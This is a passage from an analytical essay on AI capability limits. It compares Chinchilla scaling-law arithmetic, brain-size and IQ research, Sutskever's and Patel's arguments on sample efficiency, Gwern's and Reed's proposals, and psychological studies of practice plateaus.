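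The estimate supports the idea that biology limits people. A person may stop improving with much of the brain's capacity unused, because life is short and reading is slow, whereas a developer can keep feeding data to a network of the same size. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also describes the brain as severely under-trained. It says that people spend only a small fraction of their time on focused academic learning and could learn from much better material.

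But a learner so short of data should gain almost nothing from a larger brain. In the Chinchilla formula, cutting the data to a ten-thousandth of the best amount multiplies the data penalty by about 13 if β is 0.28, or by about 29 if β is the corrected value of 0.3658. The data penalty would be 16 to 28 times the size penalty. A 30% larger brain would reduce the sum of the two penalties by at most 0.5%.

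A language model trained on so little text for its size would perform very poorly, but people don't, so brains must learn by a rule with quite different constants. This also weakens the figure of 10,000, which comes from applying a ratio measured in AI models to brains, even though brains evidently learn differently. Gros treated 15 years as enough to train a human brain fully. He and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* both reason from AI scaling laws, but they disagree about whether an adult brain is fully trained or has barely begun training.

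### How closely brain size tracks IQ

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because analysts can reasonably choose different studies and methods, the team also ran the analysis in many other ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. The first brain-scan study had reported 0.51, but most later studies found much weaker relationships.

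A correlation of 0.24 means that someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ, or about 0.6 points of a 10-point difference between two people. Pietschnig and colleagues give 0.9 points, which is 6% of 15 points rather than 10.

Better measurement may somewhat raise the estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* notes that earlier studies with better intelligence tests found correlations of up to 0.39. Even a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 85% of the variation in intelligence unexplained by brain size.

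At least part of the relationship seems to be causal. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) used inherited gene variants from 11,289 people as a kind of natural experiment, and concluded that a larger surface area in one region at the front of the brain leads to higher intelligence. However, according to the review, men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

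A bigger brain helps a little, about as much as Millidge would expect from scaling laws. Human brain sizes vary less than twofold, so the weak correlation doesn't show that a much bigger brain would help only a little. One commenter on Millidge's post compared the human data to results from AI models trained with slightly random settings, on chips that each make different multiplication errors. Anyone looking for a scaling law in those results would mostly find noise. Comparing species averages removes much of this kind of noise, which makes the effect of brain size easier to see.

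*AI self-improvement is possible* argues that if larger brains were enough for human-level intelligence, several unrelated species should have approached it at similar rates, but dolphins and elephants did not. Millidge answers that primates pack their neurons more densely than other mammals, so an elephant's larger brain is not necessarily better. If so, brain design matters even between species, because it determines how much useful network fits into a given volume.

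### Millidge's four explanations

Millidge suggested four ways to resolve the puzzle and was not confident in any of them. They lead to very different conclusions about what compute can achieve.

Small differences in error may make large differences in what someone can do. Suppose a problem takes 500 steps and a thinker gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance of making no mistakes is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. If the error rate falls by the same 8.5% as in the worked example, to 0.915%, that chance rises to about 1%, so the thinker solves about 50% more problems. Millidge speculated that people are at a point where each small reduction in error makes many more tasks possible. The number of tasks solved might then rise in proportion to the number of parameters, and scaling laws would greatly understate the value of compute. This possibility gives the fixed-brain view its strongest support,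 because a larger network would then give an AI what a gifted person has.

It is also possible that human differences are objectively tiny. Test designers choose questions that some people can answer and others can't, and leave out the vast number that everyone or nobody could answer. This makes small differences look large. If so, an AI would need little extra compute to go from average to exceptional, but passing the best humans would not by itself mean much on an absolute scale. Millidge thought this explanation was partly right but incomplete, because the ability to make technological advances is useful and not an artefact of testing.

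A third explanation is harmful mutations. Everyone inherits some, and people with fewer of them may have brains that work closer to their design. Millidge guessed that mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would do little damage to a task the brain finishes in one quick pass, such as recognising an object, but it would ruin long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last. It would also slow people's reactions, because a noisy brain needs longer to be sure of what it has seen. Reaction time correlates with IQ.

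On this account, a person with no harmful mutations would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and so would a machine that matched the brain's design and size without its faults. Some forecasters estimate the compute needed for human-level AI from the amount of computation in a brain, and Millidge noted that they would then be aiming well above real people. Ordinary human ability might need less compute than they think. But scale would explain very little of the difference between people. Einstein's brain would have had fewer faults, so his achievements would not be evidence about what a larger brain can do. Selecting embryos for intelligence would also approach a ceiling as the harmful mutations ran out, unless brain size increased as well.

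The last explanation is that people's brains differ in architecture, the general plan of how a network is connected. Some people might have a plan that makes better use of the same number of neurons. Millidge doubted this because he knew of no brain-scan studies that had found such differences. Architectures should also come in a few distinct types, whereas IQ varies smoothly. These objections might not apply to differences in fine wiring.

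A reader suggested that people might differ in their hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training, such as how strongly each new example changes the network. Millidge agreed that this explained smooth variation better than architecture did. He added that large AI models usually tolerate small changes in these settings, so the brain may be more sensitive to them than AI is.

He leaned towards explaining the result by a combination of harmful mutations and tasks that become much easier with slightly less error. He thought the choice of test questions probably exaggerated the result a little.

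### If talent is better design

If gifted people mostly have better-built brains, as the mutation, architecture and hyperparameter explanations all suggest, their success does not show that more compute would bring AI similar gains. The post about Einstein argues in effect that he achieved more without having more compute, and concludes that forecasting AI's abilities from compute is unlikely to work well. Carl's list mixes scale with design, since ten times as many neurons is more scale but a full set of helpful gene variants is mostly a better design.

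Compute may still make up for a worse design. Designs can differ in the Chinchilla formula's coefficients, A and B, or in its exponents, α and β. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argues that the power-law pattern comes from the structure of natural data, and that a network's architecture affects the coefficients. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) similarly fits the Chinchilla data with fixed exponents and estimates only the coefficients and the floor.

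If only the coefficients differ, enough compute will always close the gap, but the compute needed rises steeply with the size of the gap. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a design that halved both penalties would be worth about 50 times as much compute. Developers who quadruple their compute every year would need almost three years to make up the difference. A design that removed nine tenths of both penalties would be worth about 400,000 times as much compute, or more than nine years of quadrupling. Nobody knows where the difference between an average brain and Einstein's would fall on this scale.

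If a better design changes the exponents, extra compute is a much poorer substitute for it, because the design's advantage grows as networks get larger. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may not be universal and can depend on how a network learns and how developers prepare its data. A developer with the worse exponent could still improve by buying more compute, but would need an ever larger multiple of a competitor's budget to keep up.

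AI may also have less to gain than people from better settings. A commenter on the Einstein post suggested that evolution never selected humans for skill at abstract physics, so a small accidental change could produce an Einstein. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning and may have found most of the easy improvements. In that case, even an AI with an enormous network could lack whatever made Einstein unusual, if that came from a feature of the brain's design that developers have not discovered.

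## The view that today's AI resembles an over-trained student

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, believes that people learn by some principle that today's AI lacks. He also believes that more of the current kind of training will not supply it.

### The two students

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, in which people write code to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career. Patel chose the second student, and Sutskever agreed.

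Sutskever said AI models are like the student who practiced for 10,000 hours, only more so. Developers gather every competitive programming problem they can find, generate variations and train a model on the whole collection. The model becomes a superb competitive programmer, but we have no reason to expect such extensive preparation to carry over to other work.

Sutskever offered the comparison to explain why AI models did so well on hard tests in 2025 while their economic effect lagged far behind. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second. He suspected that developers made the mismatch worse by basing their reinforcement learning tasks on the tests they wanted their models to do well on.

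A high score is good evidence of talent after 100 hours of practice but much weaker evidence after 10,000, because by then practice alone might account for it. The extra practice did not make the student any less able. If AI models are like the 10,000-hour student, their rising scores mostly show that developers have trained them on more tasks like those in the tests. More compute spent on practice would then raise the scores without adding aptitude. The analogy can't establish that AI models are like this student, but experiments can measure how far training in one skill improves others.

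Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had studied with one as an undergraduate. That answer doesn't explain what "it" is. Patel also wondered whether pre-training is like 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets without extra effort, because the practice is already somewhere in the text. Sutskever replied that the main strengths of pre-training are that there is a huge amount of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to include. He added that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on that data.

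His view doesn't imply that AI has a ceiling. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He takes people as proof that a better way of learning exists, though he says it may be hard to reproduce if neurons do more computing than we think. In terms of o(i, c), he expects more progress from builders who know something new than from a larger c.

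### Patel's comparison of data

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, quantifies the missing aptitude, which he treats as sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, 15 hours a day for 18 years, they take in about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has therefore had about 100,000 times as much text as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had about a million times as much.

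Patel's other examples come from physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if we count the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. When Patel wrote, AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still could not perform complex, open-ended tasks with a robot arm.

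Office skills show the same pattern. For each skill, Patel says, developers pay at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice. He asks the reader to imagine needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word document.

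Patel concludes that AI has improved mainly because developers have supplied more and better data, and that its sample efficiency may hardly have changed. He cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A competitor can collect training data by querying a public model but can't discover its training methods that way, so he reasons that data must matter more. But methods also spread through published research and staff who change employers, so the short lag is weak evidence for his conclusion, though the gap in data does not depend on that conclusion.

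### Could a larger model close the gap?

Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, but Patel argues that size alone won't give AI human sample efficiency. He puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, another one or two tenfold increases in size would bring models to roughly the brain's scale. But he says even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, a figure that can be derived from the Chinchilla formula.

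Start with a model whose developer has divided compute between size and data in the best way. Compute is proportional to N times D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. The larger size cuts the size penalty by α percent, and the smaller amount of text raises the data penalty by β percent. At the best division these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. With the original exponents, that ratio is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, so the two penalties add up to about 1.82 times the data penalty.

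Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss gets any worse. Because the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can divide the amount of text by

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor is 2.05^(1/0.3658), or about 7.1. With either set of exponents, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten, while the gap is a factor of at least tens of thousands.

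The calculation assumes that size and data affect the loss separately. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that this isn't quite true. In the paper's training runs, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict, and the Chinchilla formula was off by several percent where size and data were most out of balance. The paper raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, k, and fits the new formula to 404 published runs and 134 of its own. The power drops out of the calculation above because keeping the loss the same still means keeping that sum the same, so only the exponents change.

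| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, 404 runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| The same runs, with the power k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, 134 runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
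| The same runs, with the power k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

So the result also holds with a different formula. If the two exponents were equal, they would have to be as low as 0.1 for an infinitely large model to need 1,000 times less data.

The starting point matters more, because a small model has more to gain from added size if it was trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. LLaMA-3 8B, trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case. If the corrected Chinchilla formula held for it, an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 170 times less text. That would still be 90 billion tokens, about 450 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

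The largest models in the Chinchilla fit had 16 billion parameters, so applying the formula to an infinitely large model also means extrapolating far beyond the data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did worst on five runs with very little text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute, for reasons nobody has established, and the team left them out of its main fit. A brain-sized model trained on as much text as a person encounters would have far fewer tokens per parameter than any of the five.

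*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests the question more directly, by estimating how well a developer could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person. The method is to train many models separately on repeated passes over the same text, discourage them from memorising it, and average their predictions. Extrapolated to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, this does as well as ordinary training would with 5.17 times as much text. In a further stage of training on mathematical text, it reduced the text needed by a factor of 17.5. These gains are useful, but they would close very little of a 100,000-fold gap.

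One reader on Dwarkesh Patel's site pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a comparison based on prediction error can't be fair to both. According to the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.7, against less than 2 for Chinchilla. A person who has read that much might also predict text badly, yet still be able to run a business. Another reader argued that a small fall in loss might take a model past a threshold where it can learn new tasks from very few examples. Millidge had suggested something similar about people. The calculation therefore shows that making a model larger can't make up for a lack of training text when it is learning to predict text, but it doesn't show how quickly a very large model, once trained, could learn something new.

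### Evolution and the senses

Developers start training a model from random numbers. If evolution was a baby's pre-training, as Patel suggested to Sutskever, it seems unfair to compare a model's trillions of training tokens with a single childhood.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome would fit into even less space, about 0.75 gigabytes, because its three billion letters come in only four kinds. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces, and that the connections that store knowledge form during a person's life. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone had suggested this to Patel in an earlier interview, saying that evolution built many loss functions for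 different parts of the brain and that they switch on at different stages of development, which amounts to a curriculum.

The genome is too small to hold a large store of inherited knowledge, but even a few megabytes could hold an excellent method of learning. Evolution may therefore explain people's aptitude, but explaining it would not give AI the same aptitude. The genome's small size does make the aptitude look more attainable, because a method that fits in it is short enough for researchers to find.

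Sutskever answers the objection by distinguishing old skills from recent ones. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have helped people a great deal with both. He remembers recognising cars well enough for driving when he was five, despite having spent most of his life at home. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, so if people learn them quickly and reliably, he infers that people simply have a better way of learning than today's AI. By this reasoning, driving is one of Patel's weaker examples, because a teenager's eyesight and sense of movement may owe a lot to evolution.

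Patel adds that evolution can't explain why a model still needs so much data after pre-training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors, and he says a pre-trained model can't. He is right about skills that developers teach by training. But a model can also learn from material in its prompt, and one of Patel's readers argued that models pick up a new language this way from much less data than people need. Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, though, so it has to read the material again next time.

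Other critics say that Patel leaves out most of what a child takes in. He estimates that counting sights, sounds and other sensations would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. But he answers that people who are blind or deaf from an early age have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for children of fluent signers, since sign languages are full languages. Blindness is better evidence, because it removes most of the sensory data.

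### Gwern's proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern also doubts that the senses explain the gap, because most sensory data are redundant and small models can learn images from a few hundred or thousand tokens each. He also doubts that children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. He doesn't think that neurons have a superior design either. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain might use, and none of them beats the standard method for training networks.

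Gwern also qualifies the claim that AI learns inefficiently. He says networks do about as well as people or animals in narrow comparisons. A model can learn an unfamiliar language from a book. When researchers raised chicks in virtual reality, a network given the same experience developed comparable vision. It is then unclear why models that can learn well from little data need so much of it in pre-training.

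He suggests that brains and AI models follow different training strategies. Developers train a fairly small network on an enormous amount of text, and it settles on the nearest solution that works, a mass of memorised facts and shortcuts. A brain is a far larger network that learns from little data, and each experience changes it strongly. In a process he calls catapulting, these large changes keep knocking the brain out of shallow solutions until it lands on one that captures the underlying rule.

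The idea builds on an effect called grokking. Researchers train a small network on simple arithmetic problems until it answers all of them correctly, but it still fails on problems it hasn't seen. If they keep training and penalise large parameter values, the network sometimes begins to solve the new problems. The penalty falls heavily on memorised answers, and the network eventually replaces them with a general method.

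A learner of this kind would remember few details and perform badly for years before it performed well, much as children do. Gwern compares today's models to savants such as Kim Peek, who could memorise whole books but couldn't explain many common proverbs. This makes the comparison with an over-trained student more specific by giving a reason why so much memorising might get in the way of understanding.

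To test the proposal fully, a developer would train a model of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million carefully chosen words. The developer would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the network. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic. A researcher would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether small catapulted models improve on them faster than ordinary models as training increases, even if the catapulted models are worse at first.

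If he is right, the calculation about infinite size doesn't apply, because its exponents come from models trained in the ordinary way. Developers would also need more compute than ever, because they would be training far larger networks. He calls the proposal speculative and says there is essentially no research on models of this size. The experiment with 200 million tokens used two of his ingredients, larger models and strong measures against memorising, and produced a gain of about five times. That is discouraging, but the experiment didn't test his learning-rate schedule or models near the size he has in mind.

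### Reed's argument from practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that greater sample efficiency, or learning more from each example, would not help models acquire most valuable skills because the necessary data don't exist.

Programming is the exception, according to Reed, because code is both the work itself and a record of it. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of somebody doing the job step by step. Reed notes that nothing like GitHub, the website where programmers share code, exists for closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group. Training on this text is like teaching a chess program with chess commentary instead of games. A model may write persuasively about a board game's strategy and still play it badly.

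Developers can build practice tasks by hand, but this is slow. Reed cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week on each task to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. He also doubts that developers can simulate what is missing, because a simulation of an unfamiliar job needs a way to mark the results. Even in programming, he says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In business, the right answer depends on what millions of customers will want, which nobody knows until those customers see a product.

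Reed concludes that AI must get its practice by working in the real economy, and that automated AI research inside a data centre would not be enough. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an isolated AI would keep improving on tests while its real abilities fell behind. Chollet argued that surroundings limit intelligence, and Reed thinks the real economy is the part of the surroundings that matters most.

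The weak point in Reed's argument is the claim that there is no relevant data. Someone negotiating for the first time has no practice at it either, but has argued with friends, read about negotiations and learned how people react to threats. A learner that can use related experience nearly always has some relevant data. Reed's argument therefore holds only if AI is poor at carrying skills from one task to another, as Sutskever says it is. Reed does say that he has seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning produces more than piecemeal progress.

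He anticipates the reply that a good enough learner could pick up each job after deployment, but he doubts that researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. A commenter on his post was more optimistic, arguing that grokking shows the ability to generalise can arrive suddenly. Synthetic data might therefore be enough to reach that point, the commenter suggested, and industries where AI is easy to introduce might supply the rest of the data cheaply.

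Even if Reed is right, the need for real practice affects how fast AI improves more than how far it can go. Sutskever also expects advanced AI to learn on the job, like a very able 15-year-old who has yet to train as a doctor or a programmer. A person can learn only one or two professions this way, but Patel pointed out to Sutskever that copies of one model could learn every job at once and then pool what they had learned. Reed does not rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it will take a long and expensive period of deployment.

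### When wasteful training pays

Patel accepts that AI can be enormously useful without learning from as few examples as a human does. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training, because that person would be old by the end and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can train a model on the same material in a data centre and then use it in billions of sessions. If teaching the model a skill cost $100 million and the model used that skill in a billion sessions, the teaching would cost ten cents a session.

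An AI that resembles an over-trained student, but never tires and can work in a million offices at once, may outperform gifted people at most office work. Many white-collar tasks are common enough for developers to train AI on them directly. How much work this leaves for people depends on how often a job presents problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel thinks software engineering presents such problems daily, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

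In a comment under Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that worrying about sample efficiency is like building a career around fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. He wrote that matching the brain might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods are certain to produce transformative models. Patel agreed that developers should keep scaling what works. But he replied that if such inefficient models can be this powerful, a model that learned as efficiently as a person and kept a machine's advantages, such as speed and the capacity to absorb far more data, would be much more powerful. A plateau in today's methods would then last only until somebody found a better method, which could use the data centres built for the old ones.

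## Why people stop improving, and how much innate ability explains

Caplan's inference from people to machines works only if whatever stops people from improving also stops machines. Since the 1890s, psychologists have measured how people improve with practice and have found several causes of plateaus, some of which would not affect a machine.

### The shape of a learning curve

Psychologists have mostly argued over two formulas for how people get faster at a task with practice. If T is the time a task takes after P attempts, the power law is

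T = a + b/P^r

and the exponential law is

T = a + b × e^(−rP)

Here, a is the fastest time that practice could bring, b is the gap between that time and the beginner's, and r sets how quickly the gap closes. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the two formulas on data from 15 experiments, ranging from simple movements to problem solving. Evans, Brown and colleagues recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) that the power law fitted better every time. It became known as the power law of practice.

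For a model of fixed size, the Chinchilla formula has the same form, a floor plus a penalty that shrinks as a power of the amount of training text. But the power law for human practice may not describe any actual person, so this similarity doesn't show that people and AI systems slow down for the same reason.

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged the results of everyone in each experiment. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted each person separately, using 17 data sets, and the exponential law fit most people better than the power law. Averaging can turn exponential curves into something like a power law. Suppose one person's gap halves every 10 attempts and another's every 100. Each closes a constant share of their remaining gap with every attempt, but their average gap falls by 28% over the first 10 attempts and by only 7% over the 10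 attempts after the hundredth, because by then almost all of the remaining gap is the slow learner's.

The choice of formula matters because an exponential learner gets close to the limit much sooner. For example, a beginner might take 10 seconds over a task that practice could cut to 2, and halve that 8-second gap in the first 100 attempts. Under the exponential law, the gap halves again by 200 attempts and again by 300. Under the power law, the same progress takes 10,000 attempts and then a million. After 1,000 attempts, the exponential learner is within a hundredth of a second of the limit, while the power-law learner is still 2.8 seconds away. So if human learning is exponential, someone who has stopped improving at a task has probably gained nearly all they can from that way of practising. This makes a human plateau better evidence of a ceiling than it would be if skill grew with the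 logarithm of practice.

It doesn't follow that AI is near a ceiling. A learning curve averaged over many people matches no one person's curve. A language model's loss is also an average, taken over a huge variety of predictions, and its smooth power law may hide many separate skills that the model learns quickly at different times. But one model makes all of those predictions, so if it has mastered the common patterns in text and is still learning the rare ones, it is still improving.

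Individual learning curves are often not smooth. Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, fit best in most tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes an experiment with four tasks in which only 14 to 22% of participants followed a smooth curve and the rest improved in steps. Destefano and Gray studied nine players of a game and found that their average curve matched none of the individual ones, since each player had different plateaus, dips and leaps.

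One of the longest records of practice comes from a cigar factory, where the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman measured ten women who operated cigar-making machines and had very different amounts of experience. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, went back to the original study and report that even workers who had made more than ten million cigars were still getting very slightly faster. The machine must limit how fast its operator can work, but Crossman's data had not levelled off. He mostly compared different workers, though, so slower workers leaving the factory could explain part of the trend.

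Crossman thought that workers try out small variations in method at random and keep whatever turns out to be faster. The better the current method is, the less likely the next variation is to beat it. If every variation were an independent draw, the chance that the latest of P tries is the best so far would be one in P. A worker could then expect about five improvements in the first 100 tries and fewer than five more in the next 9,900. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated such a search and found that the power law and the exponential law both fitted the results almost perfectly, so we can't infer why a learner slowed down from how well a curve fits. A random search slows down for machines too. More compute allows more tries, but each new improvement tends to take more of them than the last.

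This evidence is mainly about speed. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who has practised a slow movement for years isn't trying to finish it sooner. Tests of knowledge and judgement are more relevant to the argument about AI, but they are harder to repeat thousands of times on the same person.

### Plateaus that gave way

Some plateaus end when the learner finds a better method. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe SF, an undergraduate with average memory and intelligence for a student. They read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one digit shorter if he didn't. Most people can repeat about seven digits.

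For the first four days of practice at recalling strings of digits, SF repeated them to himself, as nearly everyone does. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his score jumped by four standard deviations. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later used ages for groups that can't be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. The blogger Lynette writes in *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?* that he got stuck again at 18 digits until he worked out how to group the groups. After more than 250 hours of practice over two years, he could repeat about 80 digits.

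Another volunteer, who did about as well as SF for the first four days, never found such a method. That person hardly improved and quit after a couple of weeks.

After all this practice, SF could still remember only about seven random consonants. His short-term memory apparently had the same small capacity as before, and he had got around it by using long-term memory, where he already kept a large stock of running times. So he did have a fixed capacity, as the fixed-brain view supposes, but his performance still improved more than tenfold. His case also shows that a learner can sincerely but wrongly believe he has reached a ceiling, and more hours of silent repetition would probably have seemed to confirm that belief.

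Other plateaus exist because nobody is trying to get past them. Edward Thorndike, a founder of educational psychology, argued in 1921 that we write illegibly and add slowly because we have too many other things to improve, don't know how to practise, or don't much care. *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop* quotes him and retells an 1896 experiment in which a researcher gave experienced typesetters a daily speed test, with no other inducement, and they got faster each day. In laboratories, according to Evans and colleagues, plateaus tend to disappear when people get enough rest and somebody teaches them the best strategy at the start. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* distinguishes real limits on performance from "spurious limits" for this reason.

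Plateaus that come from boredom or contentment provide no evidence about AI, because a developer doesn't have to persuade a model to care about practising. A poor method can also cause a plateau, and that kind might provide evidence, because a model could be near the limit of what its way of learning allows, as SF was on his fourth day.

### Learning against forgetting

Doctors in training have strong reasons to improve, but they level off anyway. In *Why Do Test Scores Plateau?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected the exam results of trainee surgeons. Their average scores in years one to five of training were 62, 70, 75, 76 and 77%.

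The trainees were still getting questions wrong, and it was humanly possible to do better. On the psychiatrists' version of the exam, where the average is 500, final-year trainees average 547, but Alexander knew some people who scored close to 700 every year. Trainees also didn't seem to be slacking off before they qualified. Those in internal medicine gained about as much in their third and last year as surgeons, who still had two years to go, gained in their third. In Alexander's own programme, every year had the same number of lectures.

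A reader suggested that the weakest trainees drop out early, which would raise the later averages. Alexander thought few people dropped out of psychiatry or internal medicine, though some leave surgery after a year. Another reader pointed out that dropouts would make the puzzle worse, because the people who stayed would have learned even less than the averages suggest.

His best guess was that learning and forgetting come into balance. Suppose that trainee surgeons forget half of what they know each year and learn enough to add 39 points. After scoring 62 in the first year, they would score 70, 74, 76 and 77, almost exactly their actual scores. They could never pass 78, because at that level a year's forgetting cancels a year's learning. This explanation could still be wrong, since two adjustable numbers can fit five scores without being right, and surgeons surely don't forget half of what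 they know every year. But the example shows that someone can stop improving while working as hard as ever and with plenty of room left in memory. A small innate difference could also matter a great deal, since a trainee who forgot 45% a year instead of 50% would level off at 87 rather than 78.

Alexander's later post, *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, proposes two reasons for the forgetting. One is decay, in which people lose memories they don't refresh. If doctors see five diseases every week, another five every month and another five every year, a bad doctor who forgets whatever she hasn't seen for a week knows five. A mediocre doctor, who can go a month between reminders, knows ten, and a great one, who can go a year, knows fifteen. They all reach these totals early in their careers and stay there.

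Decay can't be the whole explanation. Each reminder makes a memory last longer, so doctors should slowly build up facts that they will never forget. Alexander also still remembered odd facts from school history lessons that he had rarely gone over since. He therefore proposed that interference also plays a part, meaning that similar memories get confused with one another. For example, he finds it easy to tell gold from silver but hard to tell yttrium from ytterbium. An acquaintance of his could learn no more than 20 Spanish words a day, but could learn another 20 Chinese words on the same day. On this hypothesis, a doctor who can keep only ten diseases apart won't learn an eleventh by seeing it more often, but she could still learn an unrelated skill such as karate.

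Alexander admits that this acquaintance is nearly all the evidence he has for a daily limit. The evidence for interference is much better. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people learn sentences about who is where. People find it harder to recall that the lawyer is in the cave if they have also learned that the lawyer is on the beach. Remembering one thing can also suppress competing memories, so a doctor who thinks of a heart attack whenever a patient has chest pain becomes less likely to think of a torn aorta. The review also finds support for decay, but reports that people can recognise their classmates' names and faces after decades.

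Caddick and colleagues found no clear evidence that long-term memory fills up. They cite an estimate that a person knows about a billion bits of information, while the cortex has about 150 trillion synapses. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many synapses it takes to store a bit. If people do stop learning because their brains are too small, the limit is more likely to be how well they can keep memories distinct, or how much they can hold in mind at once, than how much they can store.

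### Experience without feedback

Qualified doctors don't seem to keep improving, even though they see patients for decades. Lynette reports that hospital patients' death rate was 3.33% when their doctor was in the first year of the job and 2.96% in the second, and that it didn't fall with further experience. Caddick and colleagues describe a review of 62 studies, 45 of which found that older doctors did worse on at least some measures. In a study in Taiwan, doctors under 35 followed the guidelines on antibiotics for children's urinary infections 87% of the time, and those over 55 only 45%.

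Ageing may be part of this, since people get slower at reasoning about new problems from early adulthood onwards. But medicine also changes, so some of what doctors learned becomes wrong. An older study found that age made no difference to doctors' answers when the correct treatment had stayed the same for 30 years, and that older doctors did worse only when it had changed.

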